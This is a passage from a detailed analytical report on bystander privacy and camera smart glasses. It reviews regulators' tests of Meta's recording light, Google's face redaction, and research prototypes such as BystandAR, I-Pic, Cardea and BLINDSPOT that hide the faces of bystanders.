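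*The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026) relied instead on long interviews with 22 people, held between March and August 2026. Bruna is a sociologist at the University of Paris-Nanterre. The EDPB commissioned the study at CNIL's suggestion, but the views in it are his own. He found the seven users mainly through social media groups about the glasses. He reached the 15 non-users through chains of acquaintances, and tried to include people from the countryside and people with less cultural capital (roughly, less education and less familiarity with cultural institutions).

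The users liked filming what they saw without getting out a phone. One was frustrated that he had forgotten to bring his glasses on a walk at the beach. But Bruna also found that people saw the glasses as a way to collect evidence against others, and some non-users regretted not having had a pair when one would have been useful. With 22 people, he could not show how common this is. Still, it complicates the regulators' prediction, because someone who dislikes the idea of strangers filming might speak less or might buy a camera too.

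### Why the victims who never find out are missing

A complaint requires that someone notices the recording and then decides to report it. The number of complaints is therefore

complaints = people filmed × share who notice × share of those who complain

Suppose that wearers secretly film 1,000 people, that 10% notice, and that 13% of those who notice complain, the highest share in the survey by Wang and colleagues. The authorities would receive 13 complaints. If a brighter recording light allowed half of the 1,000 to notice, and the same share complained, the authorities would receive 65. The light would have worked as its designers intended, but judged by complaints, the problem would look five times worse even though the amount of filming had not changed.

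Complaints can also go unresolved. Doughty Street Chambers mentions a case in which police reportedly opened an investigation but lacked the information to continue it. Press reports have a different bias because journalists look for shocking cases, and the number of articles depends partly on how interested readers are that month.

Identification is the hardest of these harms to measure. A wearer can look up a stranger from across a café without posting anything or saying a word. Almost no victims of such a lookup would notice, so there would be almost no complaints, however many victims there were. Kashif Hoda learned what I-XRAY had done only because the students published their video. Reporters can't easily interview victims who don't know they were identified. A survey might include such victims by chance, as CNIL's may have, but their answers to a question about risk would look like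 anyone else's.

To find the affected bystanders, researchers would need records from wearers, such as which faces the software looked up and what names it returned. Some wearers might share their logs for a study, but those who use the glasses to stalk people are unlikely to volunteer.

### What blind wearers gain

For someone who can't see well, the camera is the main reason to wear smart glasses. The glasses can read out a letter or the small print on a packet of tablets and describe what is in front of the wearer, while leaving the wearer's hands free to hold a cane, for example. The EDPB lists audio assistance and real-time hazard warnings among their uses, and a former podiatrist whom Bruna interviewed said the descriptions were especially useful to people with visual disabilities.

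Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester who sells Ray-Ban Meta glasses, wrote to the Guardian in August that most of his buyers have impaired sight or learning difficulties, according to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026). He described a customer who can barely read and now uses the glasses to listen to labels and letters. An optometrist's customers are more likely than most to have poor sight, so his sales can't be used to estimate what share of the 7 million pairs serve this purpose. Aboulafia (2026), in *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, doubts that Meta has given disabled people's needs much priority, though a product can be valuable to people who were not its main market.

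These benefits are much easier to measure than the harms. A blind wearer can describe what the glasses do for him, and researchers could time him finding a door or sorting his post with and without them. A comparison based only on measured effects would favour the glasses, because every bystander who never found out about a harm would count as unharmed.

Other people's misuse also harms blind wearers. Brassington wrote that after a week of British press coverage about "pervert glasses", his patients had begun to worry that strangers would assume the worst of them. Blind wearers also cannot always follow the usual advice, such as CNIL's recommendation to inform people nearby, because they may need the camera to find out whether anyone is there.

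## Do the glasses on sale warn the people around them?

The only warning bystanders usually get from camera glasses is a small white light on the front of the frame. The light protects them only if it is visible from where they are and they notice it, understand that it means the camera is in use, and can do something about it, such as turning away or asking the wearer to delete the video.

Official tests of the light on Meta's glasses have concentrated on whether it is visible, and two German authorities disagree on this. Even if the light is visible, an older experiment with laptop webcams suggests that many people would not notice it if nobody had told them to look for it.

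### What the Hamburg authority examined

On September 10, 2026, Hamburg's data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta's and Google's services in Germany, published a 53-page report on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. According to PPC Land, the authority's staff set up the glasses in a laboratory, took the frame apart and ran Meta's app on a Google Pixel 7 phone with Android 13. They also intercepted the app's network traffic and used Meta's account pages to request the data Meta held about their use of the glasses.

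They couldn't inspect much of the system. They couldn't read the memory chip because it had no accessible contacts, and most of the traffic was encrypted. The exception was a diagnostic channel that sent Meta the phone's model, its software version and a persistent identifier whenever the app synchronised. The examination is therefore much better evidence of how the glasses behave outwardly, including when the light comes on, than of what Meta does with the pictures.

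Accounts differ on which glasses the authority tested. PPC Land names the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer of 2023, as does Reuter (2026) in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*. But in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, an article for the German newsroom Correctiv, Nicolaus (2026) writes that the authority examined both generations. The findings about the light apply to both generations, so the authority probably took the older model apart and at least observed the newer one.

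The light on the first-generation glasses flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photograph, and alternates between dim and bright during a video. The second generation's light alternates between off and bright, and the authority found this stronger contrast somewhat easier to see.

The results were worse when the wearer asked Meta's AI about the surroundings, for instance to translate a menu. The first generation's light only glowed dimly, and the second generation's did not come on at all. People who know what the light means could assume that the newer glasses' camera is off when a picture of them may be on its way to Meta's servers.

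Even when the light is on, its visibility depends on distance, angle and daylight. According to Nicolaus's summary of the findings, only people close to the glasses and looking at them almost head-on could regularly tell that the camera was recording. The light was even harder to see in sunshine. PPC Land describes it as "essentially invisible" outdoors, but the passage Reuter quotes from the report makes the weaker claim that it is perceptible only to a limited extent.

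Physics predicts this pattern. A bystander's eye receives a twenty-fifth as much light from the LED at five metres as at one metre. Direct sunlight is roughly 200 times as bright as office lighting (about 100,000 lux against 500), so in sunlight the frame around the LED reflects far more light and the LED stands out less. The same LED can therefore be obvious across a restaurant table in the evening but very hard to see across a street at noon.

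The authority also examined parts of the system that no bystander could observe. It found face recognition tables in the app's database, with names such as "face_group" and "face_low_confidence_pair". All of them were empty, but this only shows that the app had stored nothing there at the time. Meta's software does use face detection, to put a masking circle over faces before it stores some images locally.

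The microphones did better, in that the phrase "Hey Meta" activated the assistant almost only when the wearer said it. The rare false starts came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis". The student making a phone call behind the wearer is therefore unlikely to set off the assistant. But if the wearer is recording a video, the microphones can pick up the call, and the recording light faces away from the student.

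### What a light leaves unsaid

The Hamburg authority concluded that the light would not give people enough information even if they saw it. It relied on a 2025 ruling on body cameras by the EU's highest court, under which people must learn the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, at the moment of recording. An LED can't convey either of these, or show whether a picture will stay on the wearer's phone or go to Meta to train its AI. The authority said wearers would have to add something, such as a pictogram or a spoken announcement.

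In its view, wearers will therefore rarely have a legal basis for recording anyone outside their family and close friends. Its main exception is for visually impaired wearers, whose interest in finding their way and taking part in social life may outweigh a bystander's interests, depending on the case. These are legal judgements about what people ought to be able to understand, not measurements of what they do understand, and a court could disagree with them.

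Someone who understands the light has more options during a long video than when the wearer takes a photograph. During the video, the man with the newspaper can turn away or ask the wearer to stop. A photograph takes about a second, so by the time he notices the flash, the wearer has taken the picture and he can only ask them to delete it. If the picture has gone to Meta for AI training, asking the wearer may not be enough. PPC Land reports that Meta's objection procedures for third parties don't apply retroactively and are considerably more cumbersome than the wearer's own opt-out.

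### Why two German authorities disagree

Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, reached a different conclusion about the same product. It enforces a law against devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for secret recording, and in 2017 it used the law to ban a smart doll called Cayla. Its decision on the glasses depends on whether people can clearly recognise that the camera is recording. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026), an earlier Correctiv article, reports that agency staff inspected several Ray-Ban Meta models at various distances and in various lighting. They judged the recording clearly recognisable to an uninvolved person from up to five metres away, and the agency sees no grounds for a ban.

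Thomas Fuchs, head of the Hamburg authority, said he could follow that decision "in the abstract" but could also have imagined a different one. He had already told the broadcaster ARD that his office's tests found the light too faint to see reliably in normal daylight, according to *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026).

Both authorities may have accurately described what they saw. The agency's staff may have stood in front of the glasses in moderate light, while Hamburg's may have given more weight to sunshine and views from an angle. They may also have disagreed about how visible a light has to be before it counts as clearly recognisable. Outsiders can't easily check these explanations, because the agency refused to show Correctiv its documentation and has no current plans to publish it, and Hamburg's report, as Nicolaus points out, leaves the distances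 and angles unclear.

Publishing the conditions would have taken little effort. Four distances, three angles and three levels of daylight make 36 combinations. Testing each one with photo, video and AI use on both generations would raise the total to 216. At two minutes each, one observer could finish in just over seven hours. Several observers would be better, and they should not be told whether the light is on, so that the testers can see how often the observers guess.

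Other checks are less informative. Schäfer reports in *Ray-Ban Meta* (2026) that the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond also found the light insufficiently visible, but does not give the viewing conditions. Thomas Schwenke, a German lawyer who disagrees with the agency, posted a video of himself recording with the glasses. One viewer complained, in a comment with nearly 2,000 likes, that the light was sometimes impossible to see even when looking for it. But a compressed video on a phone screen does not reliably show how visible the light is in person.

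The inspectors at both authorities also knew that the glasses had a light and were there to look at it. The agency's conclusion about an "uninvolved" person was a prediction about people who know nothing of the test, based on what its own staff could see.

### Do people notice a light they aren't looking for?

To measure whether people notice a recording light, researchers have to hide the purpose of the study. In *Somebody's Watching Me* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested a laptop's webcam light by telling 98 people that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk, and at a random moment the webcam recorded for ten seconds with its blue light on. The participants then took a short test on paper in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded for another ten seconds.

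Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, without mentioning the webcam. About 28% of participants described the light or the webcam coming on during the computer task, and nobody did for the paper task. The researchers then showed participants a list of possible events, some of which had not happened, such as the computer rebooting. Given this list, 45% said a light had come on during the computer task, and 5% said so for the paper task.

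The true figure for the computer task is probably between 28% and 45%, since a list can prompt both real memories and guesses. The webcam recordings offer some support for the higher figure, as 49% of the 94 participants who let the researchers use their recordings looked at the camera during the task. But the light was on in every recording, so the researchers could not compare this with how often people glance at a webcam when its light is off.

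People who noticed the light did not always understand it. Of the 44 who reported the light during the computer task, 20 did not also tick the answer saying the webcam had begun recording, although some may have thought they could choose only one answer. In the researchers' earlier online survey of 492 webcam owners, 19 had seen their webcam's light come on when they weren't using it, and 18 of them had put this down to normal behaviour or human error.

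A second experiment tested a much more conspicuous warning. For 44 of 81 new participants, a translucent red camera symbol flashed across the whole screen when recording began, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking. The other 37 saw only the usual light.

| | Noticed, computer task | Noticed, paper task | Said the webcam was recording, computer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light only | 41% | 5% | 38% |
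| Blue light and red symbol | 93% | 59% | 25% |

The symbol more than doubled noticing during the computer task but did not improve understanding. The lower figure for understanding could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Some participants remembered only red arrows or shapes. A brighter light on glasses might have the same problem, with more people seeing it but no more of them knowing what it means. Making the light blink may not help much either. Portnoff and colleagues tried a blinking webcam light in a pilot study and found no significant improvement, though their hardware could blink only once every two seconds.

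These percentages don't apply directly to glasses. A laptop's light shines at the user from about arm's length, whereas a stranger's glasses may be across the room. But the webcam recorded for only ten seconds, while a wearer may film for minutes, and people often look at the face of someone they are talking to. The friend sitting opposite the wearer is somewhat like the participants at the screen, while the man with his newspaper is more like those working on paper, almost all of whom missed the light.

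A similar experiment with glasses would be easy to design. Participants could arrive for an unrelated study and share a waiting room with a researcher wearing the glasses. The glasses' light would come on for a randomly chosen half of the participants. The researchers would then ask participants what they had noticed, first with an open question and then with a list. Answers from the half for whom the light stayed off would show how many people report a light that was never on. The researchers would have to ask afterwards for permission to use the data, but this need not ruin the study, since only four of the 98 webcam participants refused.

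The tests cover different steps:

| Test | Visible | Noticed | Understood | Able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg authority | Judged by staff | Not measured | Legal assessment | Legal assessment |
| Federal Network Agency | Judged by staff | Inferred | Inferred | Not measured |
| Portnoff and colleagues (webcams) | Assumed | Measured | Partly measured | Not measured |

### Could a sound do better?

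Unlike a light, a sound doesn't require anyone to look in the right direction, so it could reach the student behind the wearer or a blind bystander. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea have long made a shutter sound to discourage secret photography. Portnoff and colleagues suggested an audio signal for people who are near a computer but not looking at it, but noted that it would fail for people with hearing problems or users who leave their headphones plugged in.

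The main difficulty with a warning sound on glasses is that it also reaches people outside the camera's view. If the picture is 2.4 metres wide for every metre of distance, as in the earlier calculation about face size, the camera covers about 100 degrees. If people are spread evenly around the wearer, only about 28% of those within earshot are in the picture. The other 72% would hear a warning about a video that doesn't show them, though it might still contain their voices. In a busy café, people might soon learn to ignore the sound, background noise could drown it out, and it would be hard to tell whose glasses had made it.

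Using both a light and a sound would alert more people than using either alone. If 45% notice the light and 50% notice the sound, and the two are independent, about 73% notice at least one. The real gain would probably be smaller, because someone watching a video with headphones on is likely to miss both. People who notice a signal would also have to know what it means.

A sound would also have drawbacks for wearers. A blind person who asks the glasses to read twenty labels in a supermarket would set it off twenty times. An exception for AI queries would prevent this, but it would recreate the gap that Hamburg found in the second generation's light.

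### How Meta's updates dated the audit

A wearer who wants to film secretly can try to hide the LED. Meta's glasses are supposed to prevent recording when something covers it, but the Hamburg authority showed that people could defeat this safeguard.

Meta changed the safeguard twice in the summer of 2026. Sweezy (2026) reports in *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings* that Meta announced in July that the glasses would shut off the camera if someone had tampered with the light, because businesses were removing the light for a fee. On August 27, Schenck (2026) wrote in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* that the company was rolling out a fix for a gap that had let people record with the light covered. Bell (2026) noted in *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record* that this was the second privacy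 update in less than two months.

An independent test supports Meta's claim about the August fix. TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'*, published on September 23, reports that the updated glasses could no longer record with the light covered at any time. Such a test can show that particular ways of covering the light no longer work, but it can't rule out every other way. A single successful attempt proves that a safeguard can fail. The test also concerned only the safeguard, and the light is still as hard to see in sunshine as it was before.

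The Hamburg authority did its testing well before it published its report on September 10. It was examining the app in autumn 2025 and requested data from Meta in March and April 2026. By the time the report appeared, the August fix had been rolling out for two weeks. Two readers who tried to reproduce a weakness it described might therefore have gotten different results, because the weakness could still be present in older software, and each could have concluded that the other was mistaken.

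The authority could check changes to the app only while it was still working on its report. In autumn 2025, wearers had no way to delete all their conversations with Meta's AI at once. Meta added that option in spring 2026, and the authority tested it and found that the deleted queries remained in a separate voice log. If Meta had made the change in October, the report would have been out of date.

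How long a finding stays accurate depends on what Meta would have to change. The LED's size and position are part of the hardware. When the Irish data protection authority criticised the light on the 2021 model, Meta enlarged it for the next model, but people who had already bought the old one kept the small light. Software probably controls whether the light comes on during AI use, so Meta may be able to fix that on glasses it has already sold. Updates can also undo a fix, so glasses that pass a test in September 2026 may fail it a year later.

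An auditor can limit the problem by publishing the model, firmware version, app version and test date beside each result. Quick tests, such as checking whether the glasses record with the light covered, are worth repeating after every major update. An auditor only needs to repeat slow tests, such as measuring the light's visibility at different distances, when the light or its blink pattern changes.

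### What Google has announced

Google described the protections in its glasses in November 2026, a month before the glasses were due to go on sale. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that bystanders told Google's researchers a sign of recording would help them most. An outward-facing light turns on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. Google designed sensors to detect a covered or altered light and block the camera.

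Google also relies on rules. Wearers must agree not to film people without permission, and the company may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms. Its app store bans apps that change how the light behaves, stream live to social media from the camera or identify faces in real time. The streaming ban would rule out I-XRAY's method, in which the students streamed from the glasses to Instagram. But Google can enforce these rules only if it finds out about violations.

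The most unusual feature protects bystanders without requiring them to do anything. When the wearer asks Gemini about a scene, the glasses should redact other people's faces before Gemini processes the image. If the wearer asks what kind of tree is outside a café, Gemini would receive an image of the tree and the people under it with their faces hidden. Google says it does not add these images to the wearer's Gemini history or use them to train AI or target advertising.

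Pogorelec describes the tamper detection and the redaction as design intentions and advises organisations to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Stinson (2026) is less cautious, writing in *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public* that bystanders can "rest assured" that the glasses will protect their privacy. An announcement alone can't justify that assurance. This one gives no rate of missed faces, and software that hides faces can miss one that is small, partly covered or turned away.

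Testing the redaction from outside will be harder than testing the light. Google encrypts the data that leaves the glasses, so a tester may not be able to see whether the faces were still in the image. A tester could check indirectly by asking Gemini questions that can be answered only if a face is visible, such as whether the man by the door is smiling. If Gemini answered correctly much more often than chance, that would show that the redaction had failed. Refusals would prove little, because Google could have set Gemini to refuse questions about people's faces even when they are visible.

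Even perfect redaction would leave other ways to identify people. The Hamburg authority says distinctive clothing and visible name badges can make someone identifiable, and covering the face hides neither. Google has also described the redaction only for questions to Gemini. If the wearer films lunch and saves the video to the gallery, the waiter's face stays in it.

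## How does software decide which faces to hide?

Google intends its redaction to hide everyone's face from Gemini, so the software doesn't have to decide which faces to hide. That rule would not suit every use of camera glasses or headsets. Corbett, David-John and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience*, give the example of a patient in memory care whose headset labels the faces of friends and relatives. The patient would lose this help if the software hid every face, but if it hid none, it would also identify other patients in the room who never agreed to it. The software therefore has to distinguish the subjects, here the friends and relatives, from bystanders.

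Implicit protections use context, such as the wearer's gaze, to infer whom to hide. Explicit protections rely on people to state a preference, for instance with a gesture or a radio signal.

### The protection loop and its weak points

*EVALUATAR* (Bukhari, Ji and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 protections for camera images and describes a loop that most of them follow. For each frame, the software collects sensor data, detects faces, decides which ones belong to bystanders and hides those. It then releases the frame to the app that requested it.

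| Step | What the software does | What a mistake exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Collects a camera frame and other data, such as where the wearer is looking | A wrong gaze reading can make a stranger look like the subject |
| Detect | Finds each face and draws a box around it | A face the detector misses goes through all the later steps uncovered |
| Decide | Labels each face as a subject or a bystander | A bystander labelled as a subject stays visible |
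| Hide | Blurs or covers the bystanders' boxes | A box in the wrong place leaves some or all of the face visible |
| Release | Passes the frame to an app, to storage or to a server | An app that can get the original frame some other way sees everyone |

A missed detection is usually the worst of these mistakes, because the later steps only process faces that the detector has found. A wrong decision does less damage if the software hides every face by default. It may then cover a friend's face, which is annoying but doesn't expose anyone.

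Errors accumulate from step to step, as they did in I-XRAY, so a test that skips a step can make a system look better than it would be in use.

### How BystandAR separates subjects from bystanders

Corbett, David-John and colleagues (2023) designed BystandAR, an implicit protection for Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset, to stop malicious apps with camera permission from analysing the people around the wearer. BystandAR receives the camera frames first and gives the app copies with the bystanders' faces covered. Bukhari and colleagues consider it the most advanced implicit protection for AR headsets.

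The software relies on how people look at each other. According to psychological research cited by Corbett and colleagues, people in conversation look at their partner more than 60% of the time. They look 73% of the time while listening, but may look as little as 41% of the time while speaking. With strangers, eye contact becomes unwelcome after 3.3 seconds at most. The share of time a wearer spends looking at a face is therefore a reasonable clue to whether the wearer is talking with that person.

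BystandAR labels every new face as a bystander. It then tracks what share of the time since first detection the wearer has spent looking at that face. At the recommended settings, the face becomes a subject once this share reaches 25%, or 15% if the wearer is speaking while looking. Speech alone never makes anyone a subject, because the sound of the wearer's voice doesn't show whom the wearer is addressing.

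Suppose the woman in the café were wearing a HoloLens 2 with BystandAR. The waiter comes into view at ten seconds, and she ignores him until he stops at the table at twenty-five seconds. She then looks at him continuously. After *t* seconds of looking, his share is

*t* / (15 + *t*)

This reaches 25% after five seconds. If she talks the whole time, it passes the lower threshold of 15% after about 2.6 seconds. Until then BystandAR covers his face, even though he is taking her order.

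When he leaves at forty-five seconds, she has looked at him for 20 of the 35 seconds he has been in view, or 57%. If he stays in view, that share takes another 45 seconds to fall below 25%. BystandAR's second rule limits his exposure by showing a subject's face only while the wearer is looking at it. But if she glances towards the kitchen during those 45 seconds, his face becomes visible again.

Using the history of the wearer's gaze also prevents a stray glance from immediately exposing someone who has been in view for a while, but it works less well for a new face. The published algorithm specifies no minimum viewing time, so, taken literally, a stranger who appears exactly where the wearer is looking has a share of 100% and becomes a subject at once.

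### Following a face between detections

Face detection is the slowest step. When Corbett and colleagues ran it on every frame, the headset ran at 11.5 frames per second while releasing frames with faces covered to an app. Microsoft recommends 60 for a comfortable display. BystandAR therefore detects faces only in every eighth frame and must infer their positions in the other seven.

BystandAR uses the headset's map of the room to keep track of faces. HoloLens 2 continuously tracks its own position and the direction it is facing. BystandAR estimates how far away a detected face is and converts its position in the flat picture into a point in the room. For each new frame, it converts that point back into a position in the picture and covers the face there, so the mask stays over a bystander's face when the wearer turns her head. When a new detection overlaps with an old one, BystandAR treats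 them as the same face and keeps the gaze history. It drops a face that it has not detected again within a set time.

The map corrects for the wearer's movement but not for the bystander's. Corbett and colleagues calculate that at 52 frames per second, eight frames last 154 milliseconds. A face 15 centimetres wide that moves sideways at 0.97 metres per second can leave its mask completely in that time.

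That frame rate applies only when no app is requesting pictures. When BystandAR releases covered frames, it runs at 33.6 frames per second, so eight frames last 238 milliseconds and the speed needed to escape the mask falls to about 0.63 metres per second, about half the usual walking speed. Someone walking straight towards the wearer barely moves sideways in the picture, but a waiter crossing the room could repeatedly have his face leave the mask and be covered again at the next detection.

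### What the 16-person study measured

Corbett and colleagues recruited 16 participants through student mailing lists and ran eleven tests, nearly all with a wearer, a subject and one to three bystanders. The wearer spent three minutes asking questions of the subject, who sat about two metres away, and then the two swapped roles. Bystanders moved around in five of the tests.

The headset saved every tenth covered frame. The researchers searched these frames with DeepFace, an open-source face analysis program, and counted each bystander's face it found as a failure. They also checked whether the subject's face was visible when the wearer was looking at it. They tried two sets of thresholds.

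| Gaze needed: alone / while speaking | Bystanders' faces covered | Subjects' faces visible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% | 99.32% | 93.63% |
| 25% / 15% | 98.14% | 96.27% |

The lower thresholds exposed slightly more bystanders but hid fewer subjects, and the researchers recommended them as the better balance. Anyone repeating the test would have to ask the researchers about the higher settings, because the paper elsewhere gives the speaking threshold as 25%.

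According to the paper's abstract, BystandAR protects "98.14% of bystanders", but the figure is a share of faces in saved frames, not of people. If a bystander is in view for three minutes and the software fails in 1.86% of frames, the face is visible for about 3.3 seconds. Every bystander in the study could have been exposed at some point without changing the result. The use of DeepFace may also inflate the figure, because an uncovered face that was turned away or poorly lit counted as a success if the program missed it, even if a colleague would have recognised the person.

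The results for moving bystanders are inconsistent. In the main tests, BystandAR covered 98.91% of faces when bystanders made large movements and 98.77% when they stayed still, so movement seemed to make no difference. In a separate comparison, it covered still bystanders' faces 97.3% of the time but a moving bystander's face only 88.3% of the time. Corbett and colleagues attribute about half of the exposed faces in their testing to movement. Since the calculation above also predicts problems at walking speed, 88.3% is probably the better estimate for a busy room.

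The same comparison included an earlier program that sorts people by visual clues such as head position, distance and focus. BystandAR scored 94.1% overall and the earlier program 82.3%, but BystandAR's entire lead came from a scene with one bystander and no subject. The earlier program classified the lone bystander as a subject in every frame, while BystandAR never did, because the wearer wasn't interacting with them. The earlier program did better with a moving bystander, scoring 91.6%. It had the advantage of processing every frame afterwards on another machine.

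The study tested how well BystandAR chooses and covers faces, but not whether it can stop a malicious app. HoloLens 2 runs only one AR app at a time, so the prototype could not intercept another app's frames. Corbett and colleagues say a real version would have to be part of the operating system. Even then, a wearer could deliberately expose a stranger by staring at them.

### I-Pic and Cardea: preferences registered in advance

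If the wearer asks a stranger for directions, BystandAR would leave the stranger's face uncovered even though the stranger has not agreed to anything, as Al Aaraj and Markopoulou point out in *BLINDSPOT* (2025). Explicit protections let people express a preference themselves, but the software must then work out which face each preference belongs to.

I-Pic (Aditya, Sen and colleagues, 2016), an early system for phones and tablets, uses face recognition to decide which faces to hide. Each user registers about 15 portraits with an online service and chooses when to appear and when to be blurred. Their phone then broadcasts the current preference over Bluetooth in encrypted form. The broadcast lets a nearby camera detect that a user is present, but not which face is theirs. To identify the face, the camera computes an embedding of 128 numbers for each face in a photograph and sends it, encrypted,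 for comparison with the registered portraits. The camera receives the key to decrypt a person's preference only if that person's face matches. If a face matches nobody, I-Pic blurs it.

Aditya and colleagues gave phones to 15 volunteers and took 387 photographs on three days, on a campus, in offices and at social events including a crowded party. They tested the whole I-Pic system on 120 of the photographs, which contained 687 faces. For 14% of those faces, the system went against the person's preference.

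This figure overstates how well I-Pic hid people. Many people in the photographs had not registered, so the researchers assumed that all 185 people posing for the camera wanted to appear, and assigned the other 502 faces a preference at random. If the random choice was even, about 251 faces should have been hidden. I-Pic showed 97 of them, or 39%, mainly because its detector missed faces. Across all the photographs, the detector found 69% of faces, but only about 32% of those partly hidden or turned away.

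*Cardea* (Shu, Zheng and Hui, 2016) added context and hand gestures. Users register their face and list the places and types of scene in which they want to be hidden, such as a particular campus or any restaurant. They can also ask to be hidden whenever a certain other person is in the picture. They can override these rules with a victory sign to allow their face to be shown or a raised palm to have it hidden. Cardea links each gesture to the nearest face, so people have to hold their hand close to their own face.

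In a test with five volunteers, Cardea hid 80.4% of the faces it should have hidden and left 91.0% of the others visible. It recognised 97.9% of the yes gestures but only 77.3% of the no gestures, which reluctant bystanders depend on. When it missed a no gesture, Cardea could sometimes still hide the person because they were in a place on the list, such as a restaurant.

However, Shu and colleagues took about 300 photographs and kept only the 224 in which the software had detected the faces. If the detector had found 69% of faces, as I-Pic's did in its own photographs, the share of faces hidden would have fallen from 80% to about 55%.

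Newer detectors and faster chips have made many of these numbers obsolete. I-Pic often needed 25 seconds to find the faces in one photograph, and Cardea could take five seconds to process a picture. How each system treats unregistered people by default is still relevant. I-Pic hides people who have never heard of it, whereas Cardea leaves unregistered people visible even if they hold up a palm, because it looks for gestures only after it has recognised a registered user.

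### BystandARIA and BLINDSPOT: signals at the moment of filming

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou wanted to let bystanders send a signal without registering their faces. In their first system, BystandARIA (2025), the bystander carries an LED that blinks a message to the camera. The system detected the signal correctly 85% of the time on average across different lighting, and 80% of the time at four metres, the longest distance they tried.

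Their follow-up, BLINDSPOT, improves the LED and adds two other signals. A bystander can swipe a hand across their face, from their left to their right to ask for blurring and the other way to cancel it. Or they can carry a tag that uses ultra-wideband (UWB), a short-range radio technology that can measure distance and direction.

The software matches each type of signal to a face differently. For a swipe, it picks the nearest face and uses the sizes of the hand and face in the picture to check that they appear to be at the same distance. It looks for the LED in an area below each face, where someone might wear it on their chest, and compares the apparent distances in the same way. These distance checks make it harder for someone standing in front of a bystander to signal on the bystander's behalf. For the UWB tag, the software converts the measured direction into a point in the picture and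 looks for a face there.

The researchers tested BLINDSPOT on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone, not on glasses. They repeated each combination of conditions 20 times per person.

| Signal | Correct, one person standing still in normal light | Correct, six people moving | Delay, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand swipe | 90–100% (1–3 m) | 82.5% | 0.15–0.2 seconds |
| LED | 85–100% (1–10 m) | 81.7% | About 0.6 seconds |
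| UWB tag | 85–100% (1–10 m) | 90.0% | About 2 seconds |

With 20 trials, the difference between 95% and 100% is a single failure. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. The results therefore show that all three signals can work, but 20 trials are too few to rank them precisely at a particular distance.

The gesture results for groups are also puzzling, because the software could not detect hands more than three metres away and the six people were between two and six metres from the camera. The software can keep following a hand beyond three metres after finding it at close range, which may explain part of the result.

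Bright light lowered the LED's success rate to 85% at three metres and 65% at ten metres in the brightest condition, which the paper describes as outdoors on a sunny day. But the researchers measured only 1,000 lux there, about a hundredth of direct sunlight, so the LED might do much worse in an open square at noon. Light does not affect the UWB signal, although the phone still has to detect the face.

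Because BLINDSPOT leaves faces visible until it receives a signal, the two-second delay gives a wearer time to take a photograph before the tag has finished identifying its owner. In a video, the tag's later signals are quicker, but only while the face stays in view. If the face disappears for more than a second, the software discards its record and treats the face as new when it returns. The face would then apparently be visible again at first, so a bystander might have to repeat the request whenever the wearer looked away and back.

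BLINDSPOT would be harder to run on ordinary glasses than on the phone. The phone's graphics processor could keep up with only about eight faces at 30 frames per second, and glasses have much less power to spare. Most current glasses would also need a UWB receiver to use the tag.

### Should bystanders have to do anything?

Explicit protections give bystanders a choice only if they know about the camera and the signal. Suppose 45% of bystanders (the higher of the two estimates from the webcam experiment) notice that a wearer is recording. If half of them make the right gesture and the software recognises 90% of the gestures, it hides about 20% of bystanders. Perfect gesture recognition would raise this to only 22.5%. To protect the others, the software would have to hide people who had made no request.

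With radio signals, people don't have to notice each camera, but everyone has to carry a compatible device. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou asked five people to try all three of their signals, and four preferred the UWB tag, mainly because it was discreet. The gesture was the easiest to use, though some found it socially awkward. We can't infer from these results how many strangers would carry a tag every day, because there were only five participants and the system's designers had just shown it to them.

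Some designs require even more of bystanders. Perez, Zeadally and colleagues (2020), in *A User Study of a Wearable System to Enhance Bystanders' Facial Privacy*, tested FacePET, goggles with lights that disrupt an older type of face detector. Sixteen of their 21 participants said they would use it or something similar. But bystanders would have to wear goggles to protect themselves from other people's glasses, and the goggles are designed to defeat one detection method, which newer cameras don't have to use.

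Registering a preference once is not always enough either. Aditya and colleagues asked 227 people how they would want photographers to treat them in places such as offices, gyms and restaurants, and only 12.7% gave the same answer for every place. Someone may want to appear in pictures of a street festival but not of a hospital waiting room. Cardea's rules allow for this, but somebody has to write them and keep them up to date.

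BystandAR requires no action from bystanders, so it can protect people who never notice the headset. But bystanders can't tell whether their faces are visible at a given moment, and they have no way to signal that they want to be hidden.

A sensible compromise would be to hide everyone by default and let people ask to be shown. Those who registered would then mostly be people who know the wearer and have a reason to appear. In the memory care example, the patient's brother could register once, and the other patients would not have to do anything. Strangers would still be shown whenever the software missed their faces or mistook them for the brother, and wearers would have to accept videos in which most people are hidden.

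### What covering a face achieves

BystandAR covers a bystander's face with a solid block. Corbett and colleagues rejected blurring because other researchers had shown that it can be reversed. BLINDSPOT uses blurring, but only as a proof of concept, and its designers say others could replace it with something stronger.

Someone who wants to identify a blurred face doesn't even need to restore it. They can blur the pictures in their gallery in the same way and look for the closest match. Take four neighbouring pixels from each of two stored portraits, with these brightness values:

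- Maya: 20, 40, 60, 80
- Jonas: 70, 90, 10, 30

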